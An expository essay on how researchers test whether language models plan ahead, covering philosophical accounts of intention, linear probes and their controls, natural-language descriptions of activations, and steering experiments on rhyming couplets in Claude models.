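Writing the equations also means choosing how to read the sentence. It could describe a chain, in which the robot fetches the key to open the shed and opens the shed to get the ladder, or three separate chores. The equations represent the chain. Someone could test which reading fits the model by leaning the ladder against the house before the robot sets off. The robot should then leave the key where it is if the steps form a chain, but still fetch the key and open the shed if they are separate chores.

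Ward and colleagues (2024) build a general definition of intention on a similar idea. As *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) summarises it, a system intended an outcome if, roughly, it would change its behaviour if that outcome were already guaranteed. For example, a chatbot that tells a user with a heart attack to call an ambulance intended the call if it changes its advice on hearing that an ambulance is already on the way. This test uses only behaviour, so it can show what an action was for but not which activations represent the plan.

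Now suppose that the model has the goal and the shed is shut. The equations give these results when researchers change one variable and the model can see what has happened:

| Change | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| $S$: the shed turns out to be open | The model skips the key and the opening | It still goes for the ladder |
| $G$: the user no longer needs the ladder | The model drops all three steps | Its information about the shed |
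| $K$: researchers block the trip for the key | The model neither opens the shed nor goes for the ladder | Its goal, and its information about the shed |
| $O$: researchers block the opening | The model does not go for the ladder | It still fetches the key first |
| $L$: researchers block the last step | The robot comes back without the ladder | It still fetches the key and opens the shed |

Undisturbed runs cannot distinguish $L = G \land (S \lor O)$ from the simpler equation $L = G$, because in those runs the model goes for the ladder exactly when it has the goal, whether or not the shed was open at the start. The two equations' predictions differ only when something blocks the opening of a shut shed. A model that followed $L = G$ would then still send the robot for the ladder, through a shut door.

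The condition about the key is easier to test because nobody has to block anything. The equation $K = G$ fits every run in which the shed starts shut, but a run in which the shed starts open would count against it if the model skipped the key.

A step can also matter only in some circumstances. If the shed is already open, handing the robot the key should change nothing. A researcher who altered the model's "key" state only in runs where the shed was already open might wrongly conclude that the state has no effect.

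The stated plan doesn't cover a missing key. A capable model would probably look for a spare, which would count neither for nor against the stated plan. It would show that the model can do things the plan leaves out.

### Definitions of planning

Interpretability researchers' definitions of planning cover much smaller plans, usually for a single later word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning in terms of individual features of a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a model is about to write the token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. A feature at an earlier position is part of a plan for $y_m$ if it passes two tests.

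The first condition, future-token encoding, is that the feature represents a later token, $y_m$. Researchers test this by converting the feature's direction into a score for every token, using the same conversion the model applies to its final vector. The later token $y_m$ must be among the highest scoring.

The second, precursor influence, concerns the feature's effect on the output. Researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's direction from the residual stream and let the model continue generating from there. The next token $y_n$ must change, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ must change, and $y_m$ must no longer appear in the output.

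Nainani and colleagues class a case as improvisation if a feature encodes $y_m$ but has an effect only immediately before the model writes it. They leave a case undecided if the altered model writes nonsense, or if $y_m$ already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to the word there.

Maar and colleagues use a weaker definition of forward planning, in which a model creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later word. In backward planning, the model uses those representations to generate the words in between. Only their definition of *successful* planning requires an effect on the later word. The representations must help to cause that word, and the words in between must make it more likely.

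Hanna and Ameisen make causation part of their definition of forward planning. They consider a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output many tokens ahead, yet the task requires no planning. If the model's activations encode the coming numbers, it might still count as planning forward in Maar and colleagues' sense, though not as planning successfully.

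Hanna and Ameisen also discuss a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may have an "Austin" state as soon as it reads "Texas", and disabling that state may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would meet their condition for forward planning. For backward planning, the "Austin" state would also have to cause the model to write "is". That is unlikely, since one can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

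The example also fails the other two definitions, for different reasons. It fails Maar and colleagues' definition because the model does not use the "Austin" state to generate "is". It does meet their likelihood requirement, since "is" makes "Austin" more likely than most other continuations would, but "is" has this effect whether or not the model has already settled on "Austin". Nainani and colleagues' definition requires that suppressing "Austin" change "is", which it presumably would not. Even if it did, the example would fail, because the definition also requires a token between "is" and "Austin" to change, and no tokens lie between them.

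That last requirement also excludes some better candidates. In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest case of planning, a model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and continues with "an accountant". To write "an" instead of "a", it must already represent "accountant". But if "accountant" is a single token, nothing comes between the two words, so the example cannot meet Nainani and colleagues' definition. This looks like an accident of wording, since the model chooses "an" because of "accountant", much as the robot's controller sends for the key because of the shed. Hanna and Ameisen consider whether a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would involve no planning. They reply that models also choose between "is" and "are" to suit the number that comes next, as in "there is 1 dog left", where a single long word is much less plausible.

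The definitions also differ in what they require of the words in between. Nainani and colleagues require these words to change when the plan disappears. The others require them to suit the planned word, by making it more likely or by "licensing" it, in Hanna and Ameisen's term. The second requirement is closer to what a stated plan implies. If researchers replaced the robot's goal with a rake that hangs by the back door, the steps would have to change to the ones for getting a rake, which don't involve a key. A change to any other steps would not be enough.

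None of the three definitions covers a condition such as "if the shed is already open, I will skip the key". Suppose a "ladder" state sends the robot for the key, then to the shed and then for the ladder, whether or not the shed is open. This would probably count as planning under all three definitions, because the state causes the last step and shapes the earlier ones. But the model would fetch the key even when the shed was already open, contrary to its stated plan.

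### Plans and forecasts

An internal state may encode a later action because the model is predicting what it will do, not because the state will cause the action. This is natural to suspect of systems trained mainly to predict text.

A student who says she is going to fail an exam may be making a prediction or stating an intention. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished the two by how the speaker would justify the statement. She would support a prediction with evidence, such as not having studied. If she intends to fail, *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* explains, her justification would be what makes failing attractive to her, such as getting out of a course she hates. This criterion is hard to apply to a language model. If someone asks a model why it will take the ladder, it can write either sort of answer, and either might be an imitation of how people answer such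 questions.

In Anscombe's example, a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, whereas if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this difference is now called "direction of fit".

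Researchers could create a similar disagreement inside the robot's controller by changing a "ladder" state to "rake" and nothing else. If the state works like the shopper's list, the robot should go for the rake. If it works like the detective's, the robot should carry on to the shed, and the state may well return to "ladder" at later positions. Researchers could also leave the state alone and push the robot towards the rake. A state that guides the robot should then bring it back towards the shed, whereas a state that only forecasts its movements should change to "rake".

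The distinction is less sharp in a network than in a shop. If later layers use a forecast of "ladder" to choose the next step, the forecast also guides what the network does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) mentions the possibility that an intention is a representation "such as to guide and control what it represents". On that view, the forecast would meet at least part of the requirement for an intention.

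In an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview about his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", the philosopher Iwan Williams raises two complications. One is that some philosophers tie a thing's function to its history. On this view, the heart is for pumping blood because pumping is what made it useful in evolution. A state that a model acquired while learning to predict other people's text might then guide the model's own writing only as a side effect. This doesn't matter for realisation as defined earlier, because that definition depends on what the state does now.

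His other complication is that the same feature may describe something while the model reads a prompt and direct the model's behaviour once it starts to write. Researchers who record a "ladder" state while the model is reading the request may therefore be recording a description rather than a plan.

An intention also does more than produce one action. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans that feed into further reasoning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists several roles for intentions based on his account, and each suggests a test of the robot's controller:

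- An intention poses a problem. Once the model has settled on the ladder, it should look for a way past the shut door.
- It restricts what else the agent can intend. The model should not also agree to lend the neighbours the key for the afternoon.
- The agent keeps track of whether it is succeeding. If the key sticks in the lock, the model should do something about it.
- The agent need not intend the side effects it expects. If the shed door always squeaks, a "squeak" state may be active in every run, but oiling the hinges should not change any of the steps.

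Williams assesses language models against five properties of human intentions. Intentions direct behaviour, can concern the near or distant future, can be specific or abstract, involve commitment, and interact with other intentions in planning. He considers two candidates for intentions in a model. One is the function vector, a state that makes a model perform a type of task. If researchers insert the function vector for opposites while a model reads "common", the model writes "rare". The other is the output feature, such as the "rabbit" feature that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

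He finds the resemblance mixed and considers commitment the weakest point. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and both seemed to influence the line. In his view, these features bias the outcome but don't determine it.

I̶t is not obvious that this counts against commitment, since people also weigh several options before they decide.

Commitment concerns what happens after the decision. In *The Will*, Carruthers describes intentions as self-sustaining, meaning that they rule out consideration of competing possibilities and hold up to some degree against temptation. Researchers could test for this in the robot's controller by slightly strengthening a "rake" state after the robot has set off for the key. Each small increase should raise the chance of a detour if the "ladder" state is only a bias, but should make little difference if the model has committed itself. However,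 the model has also written the word "ladder" in its announcement, and that word could keep the plan stable even without an internal commitment.

### Four rival explanations

Suppose researchers find a "ladder" state that is active before the model announces its plan and throughout the errand, and the state, the announcement and the robot's actions all match. The model may be reporting, and then carrying out, a plan contained in that state, but there are at least four other possible explanations. The tests below again use the rake by the back door, which the robot can reach without a key.

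| Rival explanation | What happens in the example | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The model rereads its written plan | The robot goes to the shed because the announcement contains "key" and "ladder" | Researchers change the announcement to one about the rake, and the robot still fetches the key and the ladder |
| The prompt causes both statement and action | The request leads to the announcement and, by a separate route, to each step | With the request unchanged, changing the state to "rake" changes both the announcement and the steps |
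| The activation forecasts without guiding | The state predicts the trip to the shed, but other parts of the network bring it about | With all the text unchanged, changing the state to "rake" sends the robot to the back door without the key |
| The model composes the statement separately from the action | The announcement imitates how people describe such errands | Changing the state that steers the robot, before the model writes anything, changes the announcement to match |

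One experiment can help test all four explanations. Researchers change the state to "rake" after the model has read the request and record what the model announces. They then replace that announcement with the original one about the ladder and watch the robot. If the model announced the rake and the robot goes for the rake despite the text, none of the four explanations accounts for the result. If the model announced the rake but the robot goes to the shed, the state affects the announcement, but something else, perhaps the text, guides the robot. If the model announced the ladder and the robot goes for the rake, the state guides the robot, but the announcement has another source. If neither the announcement nor the robot's behaviour changes, the state may be a forecast or only a trace of the request.

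If researchers make a state artificially strong, it might override text that would normally guide the robot, so they should also edit the announcement while leaving the state alone, as in the first row. It would also be better for the user to ask for something to reach the gutter with than for "the ladder", so that the model has to choose the ladder on its own. If the request names the ladder, the goal is already in the prompt, and the case would be undecided under Nainani and colleagues' rule.

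Of the four, rereading is the least worrying for the user, because the user can also read the written plan that the model is following. But if the "ladder" state is only part of how the model reads that plan, monitoring the state would not reveal a plan that the model had never written down.

Asking the model about its plan cannot separate these explanations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* makes the general point that genuine introspection looks the same as confabulation in conversation. The researchers therefore insert representations of known concepts into a model's activations and measure the effect on its reports.

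Repeating the same request many times does not help much either. Given the same text, a model computes the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, until it randomly samples a different token. If its stated plan uses the ladder in some runs and a chair in others, and the robot's actions match each time, the runs first differed in a word the model had written, so rereading that word would explain the match.

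## Testing whether activations carry the plan

The robot's "ladder" state was invented for an example. In a real model, researchers start with thousands of unlabelled numbers at every token and must find out whether any of them carry information about the plan. They usually use a probe. A probe doesn't change the model, so it can provide only co-occurrence evidence, meaning evidence that an activation is present when the model states a plan or carries it out.

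### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose the household robot runs 1,000 errands. Each request describes a job, such as clearing the gutter, without naming a tool. The model writes a short plan and then sends the robot for the ladder, the rake or the broom. Some plans name the tool, and others say only that the robot will fetch something suitable. A researcher wants to know whether the activations at the end of the written plan already carry the choice of tool.

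1. For each errand, the researcher saves the activation vector $h$ at one layer, at the last token of the written plan, and labels it with the tool the robot later fetched.
2. The researcher sets aside 600 errands for training, 200 for choosing settings such as the layer, and 200 for the final score.
3. The probe has a list of weights $w_t$ and a constant $b_t$ for each tool $t$, and converts the activation into a probability for each tool:

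$$P(t \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_t \cdot h + b_t}}{\sum_s e^{w_s \cdot h + b_s}}$$

4. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct tool. The language model itself does not change.
5. On the last 200 errands, the researcher counts how often the probe gives the highest probability to the tool the robot fetched.

Suppose the probe predicts correctly on 156 of the 200 errands, or 78%. The robot fetches the ladder on 40% of errands, so always guessing "ladder" would be correct on 80 errands.

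The probe is linear because it only adds up weighted entries of $h$. Researchers also use small neural networks as probes, which can find more complicated patterns, but their success is harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property that can be computed from the model's input. If the activations encode the word "gutter", such a probe could learn to associate gutters with ladders, even if the model had not yet chosen a tool. A linear probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the plan is absent, because the information may be at another position or in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

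### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

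| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have reached its score mostly by memorising. When the task was to find the word each word grammatically depends on, a network probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

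Hewitt and Liang attach random labels to words, but a plan belongs to a whole errand, so the robot experiment needs its own control. Suppose the 1,000 errands consist of 100 requests, each made ten times in differently arranged gardens. The researcher draws a random tool for each request, keeping the original proportions of tools, and labels all ten errands with it. If the probe scores 55% on these labels, its selectivity is 78 − 55 = 23 points.

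*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Others doubt that the control task measures the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is almost trivial, since the best possible solution is to look up each word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a randomly initialised one. The score therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes words easier to identify.

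An untrained network is also a useful control by itself. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can decode a good deal of information even from random features. A network with random weights still produces different activations for "gutter" and "leaves", and a probe can learn which tool goes with each. If the probe scored 70% on an untrained copy of the robot's model, what the model learned in training could account for at most 8 points of the probe's 78% score on the trained model.

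Held-out topics test whether the probe depends on the particular jobs in its training set. The researcher might train it on garden jobs and score it on garage jobs that need the same three tools. The control task doesn't work with this split because its labels are random, so the labels for garden jobs don't help predict those for garage jobs. Control accuracy would fall to about the base rate however much the probe had memorised, so the researcher needs a separate split to measure selectivity.

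A probe can pass both tests by detecting something that is only correlated with the plan. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes experiments in which a probe scored above 50% on a concept absent from the representation, because the representation contained a correlated feature. The score rose with the strength of the correlation. If jobs that need a ladder are usually high up, in gardens and garages alike, a probe could detect "high up" and appear to detect the robot's plan.

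### What the text already gives away

For plans, a text-only baseline matters more than any of these controls. *Excess Separability*, which concerns a different use of probes, argues that the controls should include the strongest classifier anyone can build from surface differences in the text. In the robot experiment, the researcher trains a second probe only on the words of the written plan, and it is right on 150 of the 200 errands (75%). The probe on activations does only 3 points better, even though its selectivity was 23 points. The control task shows that this probe did more than memorise requests, but most of what it found was already in the written plan.

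Subtracting one score from the other can mislead. Suppose a model's activations encoded the tool only when the plan failed to name it. A probe on those activations would do badly overall, so the subtraction would suggest that they contained nothing useful, even though they would supply what the text lacked. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives one probe both the baseline and the activations, and another the baseline alone. The difference between their scores measures what the activations add. For coarse parts of speech, this method raised the estimate of what ELMo's second layer adds to the words themselves from 0.16 to 0.20 bits. If the robot researcher's combined probe also scores 78%, the gain is still 3 points.

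A three-point gain on 200 errands is 6 errands. Suppose the combined probe and the text probe differ on 20 errands, with the combined probe right on 13 and the text probe right on 7. If each were equally likely to be right on those 20, the combined probe would be right on at least 13 about one time in eight, so this result is weak evidence that the activations add anything. The extra 6 errands could also have come from the request, because the activations also reflect its word "gutter", while the text probe was given only the written plan. A fairer baseline would use the text of both the request and the plan.

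Even a large, reliable gain would not mean that the activations held information missing from the text. A model computes its activations from the text, so anyone with unlimited computing power could extract from the text whatever the activations contain. Hewitt and colleagues compare an encrypted document with its decrypted version, which carry the same information about the topic, although only one is readable. They therefore define the gain relative to a family of probes $V$, such as all linear ones:

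$$I_V(h \rightarrow Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, h)$$

Here $Y$ is the tool, $B$ is the baseline text, and $H_V$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after using the best probe in the family. A gain means the model has already computed something that a probe in this family could not compute from the text.

A small gain from adding activations to the text also doesn't show that the model has no plan. If a model plans and describes its plan accurately, the text and the activations will agree, and the text alone will predict nearly every choice. The test is therefore informative only on errands where the text leaves the choice open.

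A text baseline also rules out Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 as evidence of a plan. Anyone who reads the 6 can work out that 12 will come three numbers later, so the activations add no information beyond the text. Hanna and Ameisen's requirement that the information play a causal role is stricter, since it also excludes information that the model never uses, even if it can't be inferred from the text.

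### Probing for a whole response

In 2023, a method called Future Lens used linear approximations to predict, from a single hidden state, what a model would write several tokens later. Its creators did not call this planning. *ParaScopes* (2025) credits such work with starting the search for future text in activations, and mentions a later debate over the "breadcrumbs" explanation. According to this explanation, the model computes information because it helps with the next token, and the same information happens to predict later tokens too.

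In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural-network probes to predict six properties of a model's whole response, mostly from its activations at the end of the prompt. Their main experiments used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, half of them trained to follow instructions.

| Property | Prompt | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | General questions | Number of tokens |
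| Number of reasoning steps | Mathematics problems | Up to 8 |
| Animal introduced in a story | The story's first sentence | Four animals |
| Option chosen after an explanation | Questions about everyday situations | Five options |
| Whether the chosen option is correct | Medical and science questions | Yes or no |
| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | True and false claims | Yes or no |

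Dong and colleagues left out stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words, so that predicting the next token would not be enough to identify it. They also balanced the classes, so random guessing would score about 25% for the animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for the last two tasks. The probes beat guessing on all of them, and their predictions of response length and reasoning steps correlated with the true values. Probes trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another did less well, but still beat the baseline. Performance stopped improving at about 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the property, which makes it less likely that the results came from a large probe memorising the data.

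Dong and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt. But they compared their results with random guessing rather than with a classifier that reads the prompt. Such a classifier might also do well, since a story that opens beside a pond may lead to a frog, and some mathematics problems clearly take more steps than others. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) raises this problem for a task called Parity, where the length of the reasoning is usually proportional to the length of the input. Some of Dong and colleagues' examples also came from partway through a response, a few tokens before the animal or answer appeared, so part of the score may reflect what the model had already written.

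The last two tasks don't obviously concern plans. A model that gets a medical question wrong has not normally planned to, so a probe that predicts the mistake may be detecting that the question is hard or that the model knows little about the subject. That could be useful for warning a user, but it does not reveal an intended action.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment, starting from 1,000 stories and keeping those that introduced one of the four most common animals. On Llama-3 8B, the only model that both they and Dong and colleagues tested, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy for which 1 is perfect, at every layer except the first. Probes on several Qwen-3 models scored below 0.5. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The second animal appeared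 in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. They also observed that the sentences would have suited many animals. For example, one model introduced a "small, curious fox", but a squirrel could also be small and curious. The replacement covered only one position in the text, so information elsewhere may have guided the choice. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the activations they probed influence the response.

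Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own responses. The estimates of models without instruction training had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the other models did only slightly better. The probes did much better, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about their plans than they can report. However, the probes were trained on many examples of the models' actual response lengths, while the models were given few or none. Estimating length may also be a poor test of whether a model can report its plan, since a person can plan an essay carefully and still have little idea how many words it will contain.

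### How far ahead the information reaches

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* used probes to predict up to eight tokens ahead in a model's written reasoning. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time. Accuracy fell for later tokens, except in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, where the accuracy at longer distances may have the same explanation as in the number series.

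In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word also comes about eight tokens after the line break. On ordinary text, their probes did no better at that distance than a guess based on word frequencies. So if a probe can predict the rhyme from activations at the line break, those activations carry information specific to couplets, though it may only be a copy of the first line's rhyme that the model doesn't use.

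Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tried to avoid mistaking what a probe had learned for what a model's activations carry. They compressed blocks of activations into short codes and measured the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about another. When a model had to find a path to a goal, its activations carried information about steps beyond the next one. When it had to follow local grammar rules, the information was mostly about the next token. This is consistent with models looking ahead only as far as a task requires. But mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show that the earlier activations caused the later ones.

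### Descriptions of activations in words

A probe can find only what its labels cover. The robot researcher's probe always outputs "ladder", "rake" or "broom", even if the model plans to borrow a neighbour's stepladder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that needs no such labels. It uses two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of a single activation vector, and the reconstructor predicts the vector from that description alone.

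Before the main training, the researchers taught both models with summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of short passages of text. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close to the original vector. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

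$\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always predicting the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The score reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions were not insightful at first but became more informative as reconstruction improved.

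Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 can complete the couplet with a line that ends on "rabbit". Descriptions of the model's activations at the line break, before it writes the second line, repeatedly mention a rabbit. To test whether the activations carried this plan, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation. When the added vector was strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd text. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have made that word more likely.

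Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that the model would be rewarded for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

They also ran checks that did not alter the model under study. They tested whether the descriptions recovered facts that the activations could be expected to contain, and whether the descriptions agreed with sparse autoencoder features, which they mostly did. To look for a private code between the two networks, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. But the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant throughout training.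 For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular Korean source that the passage did not mention.

A false description can still lead to a good reconstruction, because training rewards only the reconstruction. Suppose the activation at the line break records that the text is a comic verse about a carrot, but contains no choice of ending. If the verbalizer writes "will end on 'rabbit'" for every such verse, the reconstructor can learn to associate that phrase with comic verses about carrots and recreate the activation accurately, even though the model has no plan to end on "rabbit".

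When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the topic did more harm than removing unrelated false ones. This is some evidence that a false claim can help the reconstructor by indicating the right subject. These differences held on average but were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

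Claims about plans are harder to check than claims about the text, because a reader can confirm that a passage mentions a particular king but can't confirm from the passage that the model has chosen a rhyme. The verbalizer also had practice in describing what might come next, since the prompt for the original summaries told Claude to pick out the features that a language model would use to predict the following text. Its description of a planned ending could therefore come from its own prediction of how such verses go. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, so the description may omit a small component that determines the ending. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes that recur across several tokens and confirming important claims with other methods.

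### Decoding intentions from the brain

Neuroscientists have tried to find intentions in human brain activity for decades. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, and to note the reading on a fast-moving clock when they first felt the urge. On average, people reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. But a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, started about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain begins to prepare the act before the person is aware of deciding.

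John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues (2007) decoded what people intended to do from their brain activity. Participants secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, then waited several seconds for the numbers to appear. A classifier identified the choice from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during the wait, with up to 71% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The classifier could not have been detecting the calculation, because the participants had not yet seen the numbers. Nobody had told them which operation to use, just as the robot's user did not name a tool.

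Chun Siong Soon, Haynes and colleagues (2008) asked participants to press a left or right button whenever they wished. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted which button they would press about seven seconds before they reported deciding, or perhaps ten seconds before, allowing for the delay in the brain-scanning signal. The predictions were only about 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A slight leaning towards one button could explain that accuracy as well as a decision could.

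These experiments also needed a counterpart to the text baseline. In 2012, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska repeated both kinds of task and trained a classifier only on participants' previous choices. It was about as accurate as the classifiers trained on brain activity. People are poor at choosing randomly, so their earlier choices help predict the next one. Brain activity that reflected the last few presses could therefore predict the next press without containing an intention to make it.

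Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) questioned what the readiness potential means. They modelled brain activity as a quantity that fluctuates randomly, with a weak upward push, and triggers a movement when it crosses a threshold. Researchers find the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. In the model, this produces a gradual rise, because activity that has just crossed the threshold was usually rising shortly before. The rise appears even though no decision had been made when it began. To test the model, Schurger and colleagues interrupted participants with unpredictable clicks and asked them to respond as fast as possible. The fastest responses tended to follow a slow build-up that had begun before the click, as the model predicts if activity sometimes drifts near the threshold by chance.

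Researchers could make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose they collect only the errands on which the robot fetched the ladder, and average the activation of a "ladder" feature over the words leading up to the model's choice. Each word the model samples may push it slightly towards one tool or another. Because the researchers selected errands on which these pushes happened to favour the ladder, the average will rise beforehand even if the choice wasn't settled until the end. They can avoid this by starting from an earlier position and including every errand, even those on which "ladder" rose and the robot fetched the rake. Researchers do this when they score a probe on all the errands instead of picking a few striking examples.

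### Rival explanations that survive a good probe

Suppose the robot researcher gets much better results. In errands where neither the request nor the written plan determines which tool the robot will use, a probe on the activations predicts the tool 95% of the time, against 50% for the best available text classifier. The result holds for new topics, and a probe on an untrained network does no better than the text classifier. Chance, memorisation by the probe and obvious clues in the wording would poorly explain these results. The researcher could then conclude that the trained model had computed something closely tied to its choice before the robot moved.

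The four rival explanations from the shed example would remain possible. In particular, a probe trained on the robot's choice of tool gives no information about where the wording of the written plan came from.

If the researcher records the activations before the model writes its plan, they cannot be a trace of the plan's wording. But this does not rule out rereading, because the activations might still predict the robot's behaviour only by predicting what the model will write, which the model then rereads and follows.

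More accurate probes cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because all of them predict the same pattern when the network runs unaltered. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter. For the robot, the probe identifies a direction in the activations to alter in the next experiment, and the layer and text position at which to alter it.

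## Testing whether the model uses the information

To test whether a model uses an activation, researchers change it during a run and see whether the output changes to match. Most planning experiments of this kind use rhyming couplets, because the rhyme is easy to score and comes several words after the model might have chosen it. The models in these experiments did not state the rhyme in advance, so the results concern unstated plans, but the same interventions work on stated ones.

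### Ablation, steering and patching

Suppose a model has just read "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and a "night" feature is active at the line break. Let $h$ be the activation vector there, $d$ the feature's direction and $a$ how active the feature is. A researcher can replace $h$ with a new vector $h'$ in three ways:

$$\text{ablation: } h' = h - a\,d \qquad \text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha\,d \qquad \text{patching: } h' = h_{\text{other run}}$$

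Ablation tests whether the model needs the feature by removing it. If the line no longer ends on "night" but is still good English, the feature was necessary for that ending in that run. If the ending stays the same, the model may not have used the feature, or another part of the model may have compensated for its removal. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists such "self-repair" in later layers as a complication of this kind of research.

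Steering adds a direction with a chosen strength, $\alpha$. If adding a "day" direction makes the line end on "day", that direction is sufficient for the ending, given everything else in the run. This does not show that the model relies on the direction in unsteered runs. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses a feature, often more strongly than ablation does.

Activation patching replaces the whole vector with the one from another run, such as one whose first line ends in "day". Researchers don't have to guess a direction or a strength, because the model computed the new vector itself. But the vector contains everything the model had computed at that position, including the other poem's topic. A successful patch therefore shows where the information is, but not which feature carries it. An unsuccessful patch may mean only that the model has another copy of the rhyme elsewhere.

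### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced how it produced this line, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected the model to improvise.

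They then altered these features in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended its line on "a powerful habit". They also suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features while adding a "green" feature from a different poem, testing each position separately. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. This counts against the idea that the "green" feature simply makes "green" more likely wherever it is active, since adding it just before the last word should then have worked at least as well.

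The features also affected the words between the line break and the rhyme. In the trace, the "rabbit" features at the line break strengthened features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a" and helped produce "like" in "like a starving rabbit". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit". In this couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to have planned forward, by choosing a rhyme in advance, and backward, by choosing earlier words that led to it.

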